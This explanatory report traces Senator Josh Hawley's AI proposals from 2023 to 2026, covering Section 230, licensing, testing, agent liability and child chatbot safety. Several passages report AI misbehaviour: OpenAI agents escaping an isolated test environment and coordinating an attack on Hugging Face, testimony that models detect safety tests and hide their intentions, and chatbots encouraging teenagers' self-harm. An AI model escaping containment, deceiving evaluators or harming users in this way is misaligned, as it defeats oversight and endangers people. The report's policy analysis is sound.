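# Josh Hawley's positions on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

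## Hawley's starting point in 2023: let people sue AI companies

Josh Hawley is a Republican senator from Missouri who has proposed more ways of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) companies than most members of his party. His proposals since 2023 include lawsuits, licenses and limits on chatbots for children. His interest in AI grew out of his criticism of social media companies, which he accused of censoring their users, hoarding personal data and enjoying a protection from lawsuits that no other industry had. In 2023, when Democrats controlled the Senate, he was the ranking member, or senior Republican, on the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, became his partner on AI legislation. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called Hawley a right-wing populist and noted his "unusual alignment" with the liberal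 Blumenthal.

Hawley could harden his stance toward AI companies by seeking heavier penalties, by covering more companies, products or harms, or by banning an activity instead of making companies pay for the harm it causes. These changes need to be tracked separately, because a senator can cover more subjects in his bills without becoming stricter about any of them.

In 2023 Hawley's preferred remedy was to let people sue AI companies. The main obstacle he saw was Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields online services from lawsuits over content that others supply. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Hawley wanted to deny AI companies that shield. He also wanted a private right of action against them, which is a statutory right for harmed individuals to sue without waiting for a government agency to act. The two measures are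 separate, though Hawley sometimes spoke as if one came with the other.

### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the subcommittee heard three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows Hawley saying that nobody in the room knew whether generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day".

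In his early questions, Hawley applied the committee's old worries about Google and Meta to AI. He cited a new paper in which language models were used to predict answers to opinion surveys, and asked what campaigns or foreign governments might do with such predictions. He then imagined a model that could use the personal data social media companies collect to work out what would hold each person's attention. Altman agreed that both prospects were worrying. He added that OpenAI did not sell advertising and would be glad if people used its product less, because it was short of chips.

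By his second turn, Hawley had listed five harms: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior, manipulation of opinion, and damage to free elections. Lost jobs came first, and his later bills on AI and employment returned to that concern. The list did not mention children, though they dominated his speeches by the end of the year.

He then asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, clarified that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and said he cared more about holding back mass deployment until companies could show their products were safe. Altman said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5, but that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed pause. Montgomery wanted companies to prioritize ethics and responsible technology rather than pause. Hawley pushed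 back, asking her whether a pause would help people develop safety standards, and she said she was not sure how practical one would be. Hawley never endorsed a pause. Blumenthal opposed one more firmly, warning that foreign rivals would not stop.

Altman had suggested licensing the most capable models, and several senators liked the idea of a new agency. Hawley said it might work, but that agencies usually get captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate. He asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said Congress could create a broad federal right of action, open to individuals and to class actions, for people who received false medical or election information or suffered some other harm.

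Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. "Well, you're not protected by Section 230," Hawley answered, but he did not think any federal right of action guaranteed victims of generative AI their day in court. The rush transcript runs some of Altman's answers into Hawley's questions, but the official record attributes this remark to Hawley. The remark is awkward for his later argument, because he went on to seek a law removing a protection he had said Altman did not have.

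Marcus was willing to keep litigation as one tool but thought it was too weak to rely on. He said that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that the law has gaps. Copyright law was unclear about AI, no one knew whether Section 230 applied, and courts had no settled way to deal with billions of pieces of misinformation, as opposed to one false statement about one person. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley also said that the threat of litigation was itself powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit.

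That is a fair reply about speed, since a company may change its product long before a verdict. It answers the concern about gaps less well, because a company has little to fear from a lawsuit if no law makes its conduct wrongful, or if the harm is spread so thinly that nobody has a case worth bringing. Hawley did think the Section 230 gap would be easy to fix, and Marcus called that fix "an important start".

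### The principles of June 2023

Three weeks later Hawley published five principles for AI legislation. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023) lists private rights of action first. The other principles would bar companies from harvesting sensitive personal data for AI models without consent, with stiff penalties for misuse; keep companies from deploying or promoting generative AI to children; stop imports of AI chips and technology from China and end American help for Chinese AI; and require a license to work on generative models. The Washington Times (2023) presented the list as Hawley's attempt to join a debate that Democrats were leading.

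Hawley's list already included bans as well as lawsuits. Only the first principle is purely about liability. Three of the others would forbid something, and the license requirement would forbid unlicensed work. Licensing also requires someone to grant the licenses, which is hard to square with what he had said in May about captured agencies. He and Blumenthal addressed that part in September with a licensing framework. But publishing principles commits a senator to little, and the bill he introduced a week after publishing these contained no ban, license requirement or fine.

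### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993, on June 14, 2023. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), would amend Section 230 in two ways. It would define generative AI as an AI system that can generate novel text, video, images, audio and other media from prompts or other data that a person provides. It would also remove online service providers' immunity in civil suits and criminal prosecutions under federal or state law if the conduct behind the claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service.

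Under the bill, providers would still have the separate protection in Section 230(c)(2)(A), which covers good-faith decisions to restrict objectionable material. Users, whom Section 230 also protects, would keep all their immunity because the bill withdraws it only from providers.

How much this would change depends on what Section 230 already covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explained that the immunity applies to information provided by someone else, unless the service helped create it. Many courts ask whether the service made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful about the content. In a case about the housing site Roommates.com, an appeals court ruled that the immunity covered an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not search tools the site had designed to filter listings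 by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

A chatbot resembles both. Like a search engine, which courts have protected, it responds to a user's words and draws on other people's writing. But it also composes new sentences. No court had ruled in 2023 on whether that protection extends to chatbots. The question was still unsettled in early 2026. In *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, described a grey area between harmful content that comes from the user and content to which the company materially contributed.

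Suppose a social network has a built-in chatbot that makes videos. A user asks it for a clip of a local teacher confessing to stealing school funds, and posts the result. The teacher never said this, but parents believe the video and the school suspends him.

The teacher can sue the user, who helped to make the clip. If the user had made it with other software and uploaded it, Section 230 would ordinarily bar a defamation suit against the network. Here the network's system produced the video, so a court would have to decide whether that was a material contribution. The network would argue that the lie came from the user's prompt, and the teacher would respond that the user typed one sentence and the network's software supplied the face, the voice and the confession.

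S. 1993 would settle that dispute in the teacher's favor, because his claim plainly involves the provision of generative AI. He would still have to prove defamation, which roughly means showing that the network published a false and damaging statement about him and was at fault. The network could reply that none of its staff knew about the clip. It might also have a First Amendment defense, which, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, could apply even where Section 230 did not. If the clip had been clearly labeled as fake, it might have humiliated him without giving him a defamation claim, and S. 1993 would not create one.

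The bill removes one defense that companies can raise against existing claims, without creating a new right to sue. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that the bill would "empower" people harmed by AI models to sue, but this is true only of people who already had a claim that Section 230 would have blocked. The bill does not include the broad federal right of action that Hawley had described to Altman. Creating one would take separate legislation, such as the AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill he backed in 2025.

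### The objections and Ted Cruz's block

Opponents focused on what the bill would cover. On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, warned that it would endanger autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, had already urged Congress to do the opposite and extend the immunity to AI-generated content in *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023).

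The fullest case against the bill came on December 11, 2023, from ten organizations that seldom agree, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Americans for Prosperity, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the industry group Chamber of Progress. In the R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), they argued that the definition of generative AI would cover predictive text and perhaps spellcheckers, and that the bill did not require the AI to have contributed to whatever made the content illegal. A social network that offered predictive text or used a language model to screen posts could therefore lose immunity even for a post its user had written unaided. It would have to drop such tools or accept liability for everything on the site.

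The coalition thought the good-faith protection that the bill left in place would not help companies much. A company has to prove good faith with evidence, so it could no longer get a weak case dismissed at the start, and the cost of continued litigation would push it to settle.

The coalition also objected to exposing websites to state laws. In March 2023 a member of the Texas House had introduced a bill to criminalize giving out information on how to obtain abortion drugs and to make online services liable for carrying it. Section 230 would have stopped Texas from enforcing such a law against websites, but the coalition argued that S. 1993 would have let Texas enforce it against any site that offered generative tools. A website might well defeat such a law on First Amendment grounds, but only by going through litigation.

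They also thought the bill put liability on the wrong party. A musician who wrote libelous lyrics and had an AI tool sing them could expose the toolmaker to a suit. Someone who manipulated ChatGPT into producing a libel and then reposted it might keep immunity as a user while OpenAI lost its immunity.

The prediction that sites would become liable for virtually all content goes too far. Plaintiffs would still need a valid claim, and a judge might decide that a claim over a hosted post does not "involve" generative AI just because the site has an autocomplete button beside the post. But the objection to the bill's drafting is hard to answer. The Congressional Research Service also read the bill as covering any claim that involves a provider's own use of generative AI, not only claims against companies that sell it. If Hawley was right in May that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, S. 1993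 would have had little effect on ChatGPT but a considerable effect on Facebook.

Two days after the letter, Hawley brought the bill to the Senate floor and asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. He interrupted a debate on the annual defense bill, so the exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He spoke mostly about children. He described a chatbot that had asked a suicidal user why he had not killed himself sooner, and cited a survey in which 58 percent of young people said they used generative AI. He said Johnson & Johnson stopped putting asbestos in baby powder once people sued. He did not discuss autocomplete, content moderation or the Texas example. He told critics he wanted technology companies to be as liable as other American companies, but not more so.

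But Hawley overstated how settled the law was. He told the Senate that a parent whose child had received suicide advice from a chatbot could do nothing in court, though no court had decided that. A Georgia radio host, Mark Walters, had sued OpenAI for defamation in June, and by late December OpenAI had not raised Section 230 as a defense. Hawley also said that every company witness he had asked that year had disclaimed the immunity. Altman, at least, had been vaguer in May, telling Senator Richard Durbin that he did not yet know the right answer and that a new technology needed a new liability framework.

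Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected that his committee had not held a hearing on the bill, debated it or amended it. He said he shared Hawley's anger at the technology companies and thought Section 230 too broad, but he wanted to withdraw immunity only from companies that censored speech, to encourage them to stop. He feared that a wider repeal would produce more censorship. He also worried about competition from China. Investors had put $38 billion into American AI startups that year, by his figures more than fourteen times the Chinese total, and he did not want to endanger that lead by "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on the industry.

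Hawley reminded Cruz of his earlier view that letting people into court was better than trying to micromanage these companies. Cruz said he was still open to liability as long as it was "focused" and "targeted". Both Republicans were willing to use lawsuits against technology companies, but Cruz wanted to define first which misconduct people could sue over, while Hawley wanted to remove the immunity and let judges and juries decide the rest.

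One objection was enough to stop the bill that day, and because there was no vote, the episode does not show how many senators would have supported it. Hawley and Blumenthal were the bill's only sponsors. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US SB1993*, lists only one step in its history, the referral to Cruz's committee on the day they introduced it.

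## Licensing and testing before release: the 2023 framework and the AI Risk Evaluation Act

In May 2023 Hawley doubted that a new AI agency would stay independent of the companies it regulated. Four months later he and Blumenthal published a plan for AI legislation centered on such an agency. Their subcommittee held a hearing shortly before the plan appeared and another just after.

On July 25 the witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he asked for a system to test and audit new models. Russell wanted regulators to take models that broke certain rules off the market, and he wanted a mandatory off switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Hawley also asked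 about the supply of chips and what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced ones.

The second hearing, on September 12, came days after the senators published their plan. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, endorsed licenses for advanced models. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was more skeptical and said that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called transparency and ethics rules half measures unless lawmakers also set real limits. Hawley pressed Smith on why Microsoft let 13-year-olds use its Bing chatbot, a concern he later took up in the GUARD Act.

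### The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act

The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, begins with licensing. Developers would need a license to build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The high-risk category could include quite small companies, because it depends on how people use the model. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. An independent oversight body would run the system and could audit applicants. It would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on employment.

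The framework does not address the hardest question, which is whether a developer that has all four programs running should get a license if its own tests show that a new model gives usable help with a cyberattack. It sets no standard that the model would have to meet and no grounds on which the body could refuse a license. It also treats registration and licensing as nearly the same thing, though registering usually means filing information, while a license is permission that a regulator can withhold.

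The framework addresses regulatory capture in one sentence, which calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. Such rules could stop an official from owning shares in OpenAI or going straight to a job there. They would not help much if the body had to rely on the companies for its technical knowledge, or if the companies drafted the testing standards because nobody else could. Other parts of the plan protect better against capture. State attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules, and injured people would have private rights of action, so a timid agency could not shut down enforcement by itself. The framework thus kept the lawsuits Hawley had proposed in May and added an agency.

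The other four parts are broader and vaguer:

- **Legal accountability:** Congress would let the oversight body and private citizens hold companies liable for harm, clarify that Section 230 does not cover AI, and directly prohibit some harms, such as sexual deepfakes of real people made without consent.
- **National security:** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
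- **Transparency:** Developers would disclose essential information about training data, accuracy and safety, give independent researchers access to data, and tell users when they are dealing with an AI system.
- **Consumers and children:** People would have control over their personal data and a right to human review of important AI decisions. Generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

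The main argument for licensing is that it applies before anyone is hurt. A lawsuit can compensate a person a chatbot has defamed, but no company could pay for the damage from an engineered epidemic, so the threat of damages may deter too little in the cases that worried Amodei and Russell.

Critics of licensing worry that it protects large companies from competition. Microsoft can afford compliance staff and auditors more easily than a startup can, so its support for licenses is less reassuring than it seems. Dally's point about chokepoints suggests a second objection, that an American license would not bind a developer in Beijing, although the government could still restrict the use of foreign models in the United States. Both objections are stronger against a license for every high-risk use than against one required only of the few companies that can afford the largest models.

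Hawley and Blumenthal seem never to have turned the framework into a single bill. In 2025 a release from Hawley's office still described it as a "framework" they had introduced in the previous Congress. Parts of it reappeared in separate bills, and the part about testing became the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

### What the AI Risk Evaluation Act would require

The two senators introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing the most powerful AI systems. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it has experience with classified work and large-scale computing.

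The U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an advanced AI system as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, the 2023 framework's example, probably falls below that threshold, since outside estimates put its training at about a fifth of that amount. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

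The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, starting from the first steps toward a training run. These developers would have to take part in the program and give the department whatever it requested and needed to run the program. That could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights, the numbers learned in training that would let someone else run a copy. No one could deploy an advanced system, including by releasing it as open source, without meeting these obligations. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

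The department would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines very broadly. They include threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and scheming, which means deceiving the people who build or run the system. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, which is hard to observe in a laboratory. "Loss-of-control scenarios" also count, and these include any behavior contrary to an operator's instructions. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that answered in English after its operator had told it to use French.

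The bill requires developers to undergo the program but does not require their models to pass. It contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although some press accounts described it as an approval system with such criteria. If red teams (testers who play the part of attackers) got a model to help them disable a power grid, the department would describe this in a formal report and recommend precautions. The developer could still release the model, provided it had cooperated. The department might gain some power to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, since a company that refused could not deploy, but the bill gives it no authority to reject a model as too dangerous.

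Congress would decide on permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

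The bill also tells the program, separately from the permanent plan, to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". It defines superintelligence as a system that can act autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The request for nationalization options is striking from a Republican senator, though the clause would not let the department take over a company.

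| | Framework, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who decides | An independent body grants licenses | The Department of Energy tests and advises; Congress decides on permanent rules |
| What is forbidden | Developing covered models without a license | Deploying a covered model without taking part in the program and supplying requested material |
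| Penalty | None specified | At least $1 million a day |

S. 2938 is therefore stricter than the framework on penalties, but it covers fewer companies and postpones the license. The two texts are mixed evidence on whether Hawley's position hardened between 2023 and 2025.

### Objections to the bill

*Review* (2025), from the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that S. 2938 gives the department no power to regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. That growth is a prediction, though the bill gives some grounds for it by asking the department to recommend licensing. Supporters could reply that Congress would have to pass another law first, and that it would then have test results to work from.

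The same review noted that the bill provides no new money. Testing frontier models takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and a department without them might do little more than collect reports from the companies. That would bring back the dependence on industry that Hawley feared in 2023.

The fixed threshold could cover too many models or too few. It will cover more models as companies spend more on computing, including some that are no longer near the frontier. It may also miss a dangerous model if better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to train it. The bill requires the department to plan for better algorithms, but changing the definition still requires an act of Congress. Collecting model weights would also give foreign intelligence services another place to steal them from, though the department's experience with nuclear secrets partly answers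 this concern.

The political objection was that the bill went against President Donald Trump. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasted it with Trump's move away from his predecessor's safety-centered approach. This conflict was still the main obstacle a year later.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported on July 21 that the agents were its own and had escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

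Until then, Hawley's case for testing had rested largely on what AI systems might do. The attack gave him an example of several of the adverse incidents listed in his bill. In September he opened an investigation into it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. That same week, a former Anthropic researcher had said publicly that the leading companies knew AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

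Hawley and Blumenthal also wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. They argued that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The incident is good evidence that a company's own precautions can fail, but weaker evidence for this particular bill. OpenAI was still testing the models, and the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. The duty to cooperate starts earlier, so the department could have examined the models and recommended better containment, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore the advice. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft by Senate negotiators that went further by letting the government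 stop unsafe releases. That draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

Neither proposal had much chance of a quick vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not "smother American innovation", Solender reported, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Hawley's bill among three AI measures whose sponsors could not say when a vote might happen. Another of those sponsors, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them.

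### The hearing of September 30, 2026

Hawley, who now chaired a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, held a subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company wanted to work with Hawley on federal safety legislation.

The day before the hearing, AI executives had met Trump and signed voluntary safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Hawley was unimpressed. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks. He accused the companies of admitting that their product was out of control, denying responsibility for it, and then asking for an antitrust exemption and the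 chance to write the rules themselves. He had earlier worried about companies capturing regulatory agencies, and now he objected to their lobbying. Without an exemption, however, competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei and Altman had both said that month that the industry should slow down.

Other Republicans on the panel were less interested in new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa as mainly concerned with staying ahead of China. Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley and asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards, and Blumenthal used the hearing to promote S. 2938.

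Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, testified that models were getting better at recognizing safety tests and might hide their intentions during them. This poses a difficulty for that bill, because a model could pass a test before release either because it is safe or because it recognized the test. Hobbhahn recommended giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development. S. 2938 would allow some of this access, since the department could ask for weights and training data early on, but it does not require anyone to work inside the companies.

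### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The remedy Hawley proposed at the hearing was closer to his position in May 2023. He called AI agents "a product" and said that people who make a product recklessly should answer for the damage. On October 1 he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It is separate from the similarly named AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July.

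The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, said that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

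According to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make operators civilly and criminally liable for knowingly running AI agents that recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

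If the bill applied to the Hugging Face attack, prosecutors could easily prove knowledge, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. The dispute would be about safeguards. OpenAI could say that it had tried to isolate the agents, and prosecutors would answer that reasonable isolation would have prevented hundreds of agents from attacking another company. A jury might side with either, but it would be deciding whether OpenAI had been careful enough, whereas under current law it would decide whether someone intended the break-in.

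This standard is milder than some alternatives. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identified a central dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause, a standard known as strict liability, or only for harm that results from a lack of reasonable precautions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a strict liability bill. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Hawley and Murphy chose the reasonable precautions standard but added criminal penalties, which neither S. 1993 nor S. 2938 would create. Their proposal is tougher than those bills in this respect because it threatens executives personally.

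The administration also supported liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", a position similar to Hawley's in 2023. But Bessent thought existing law was sufficient. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that legal experts doubted this, and cited the lack of precedent on how to divide blame between a model's developer and its user. If they are right, the White House needs something like Hawley's bill for its policy to work.

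Hawley and Murphy probably have not formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but Hawley's release, carried by the Targeted News Service, describes them only as announcing it. A day later, LaCasse still wrote of "plans" to introduce it. None of these accounts gives a bill number, which the Senate assigns on introduction.

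The latest action listed on LegisLetter's *S. 2938* tracking page is the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Ted Cruz, who blocked S. 1993 in 2023, now chairs that committee. After the Republicans lost the midterms, Hawley urged his Senate colleagues to pass legislation while they still had a majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). If S. 2938 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Hawley will have to reintroduce it.

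## Chatbots and children: the 2025 hearing, the AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act

Hawley's proposals to protect children have gone further in the Senate than his bills on testing and hacking. In April 2026, a Senate committee unanimously approved one of the child-protection proposals, the GUARD Act. The bill followed an inquiry into Meta that Hawley opened in August 2025.

Reuters had reviewed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out for staff what the company's chatbots could say. According to the Reuters story, which Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on flirting with children,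 Meta removed them, said they contradicted its policies, and admitted that it had enforced those policies inconsistently. How often the chatbots acted on the rules is disputed.

On August 15 Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, demanding every version of the rules, Meta's safety reviews, and documents showing who had changed the rules and why (Senator Hawley's office, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). He also wanted to know whether Meta had misled the public or regulators. Meta tightened its chatbot training for teenage users later that month and eventually handed over some materials, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*.

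### The hearing of September 16, 2025

Hawley held the hearing as chair of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, where Richard Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Three parents and two experts testified under oath. Hawley had invited the companies and Zuckerberg, but none of them came. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

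A mother from East Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said her teenage son began using Character.AI in 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots with invented or celebrity personas. She alleged that the chatbots encouraged him to hurt himself, drew him into sexual conversations, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. At the time of the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment center. She said that when she sued, the company forced the case into arbitration, a private process outside the courts. It relied on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. Hawley called this an offer of $100 and Doe agreed, though her opening statement had described it as a cap.

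Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Florida, lost her son Sewell Setzer III to suicide in 2024, when he was 14. She alleged that Character.AI chatbots had posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists, and had never told him to seek help from a person when he confided suicidal thoughts. She said the company had claimed First Amendment protection for the messages, an argument the court had so far rejected.

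Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework. Raine testified that over six months ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged Adam from letting his family see that he was in danger. Raine asked OpenAI to either guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used.

The deaths are established, and Hawley displayed some of the messages to Doe's son, but whether the chatbots caused the harm is harder to establish. Teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy, and nobody was at the hearing to argue the companies' side. Doe's main evidence was timing. She said that her son had no history of self-harm and that it began when a chatbot introduced the idea.

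Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, presented results from chatbot tests that his organization had run with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, using accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, reported that Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations that clearly referred to self-harm or suicide. The Washington Post corroborated many of the findings. Such tests can show that a safeguard fails without anyone having to determine why a particular child was suffering. But because testers look for failures, their results do not show how often ordinary teenagers encounter such failures.

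Torney recommended age checks, limits on companions for under-18s, liability for harm to children, and mandatory safety testing with public reporting of failures. He also asked Congress to leave states free to write their own AI rules. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted a ban on chatbots posing as psychologists, persistent reminders that users were talking to AI, and strong default privacy for minors. He acknowledged that AI's long-term effects on children needed much more research.

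Some of the numbers became less precise as people repeated them. Torney said in written testimony that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions, which his organization defines to include ChatGPT when people use it for emotional support. Two days after the hearing, Hawley extended his inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap. He wrote in his letter that more than 70 percent of American "children" were now using chatbots (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

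### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin said at the hearing that the quickest remedy was to let victims go to court. On September 29 he and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, which would classify AI systems as products. This classification matters because product liability law holds sellers responsible for dangerous goods, and Blumenthal noted at the hearing that AI companies had defended themselves by arguing that a chatbot is a service.

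Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable if one of these failings led to the harm:

- It did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the system that the system did not meet.
- It released a system with a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous, whether people used it properly or misused it in a foreseeable way.

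The bill would make a developer strictly liable for a dangerous defect, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". That standard is tougher than the one in the AI Agent Accountability Act of 2026, which requires only reasonable precautions.

A deployer is anyone who uses the system or runs it for others. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if its own intentional misuse caused the harm. It might also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. Otherwise a court would normally dismiss the deployer from the case.

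Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. S. 1993 did not include this federal right of action.

Doe's claim illustrates the difference between the two bills. S. 1993 would only have removed the Section 230 defense, which was not among the obstacles she described. Character.AI could still have invoked the arbitration clause and the $100 cap, and argued that its app was not a product. The AI LEAD Act would make the app a product by law and make terms unenforceable if they ruled out going to court or unreasonably limited liability. She would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, and the time limit on her son's own claim would not start until he turned 18.

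To win a claim of careless design, she would ordinarily still have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Her lawyers might describe a chatbot that stops role-play when a user mentions self-harm and directs him to a person who can help. A claim about missing warnings might be easier, because the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18. The company could reply that her son's troubles had other causes or that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' messages. The bill says it does not implicate "expressive speech", but a court could disagree.

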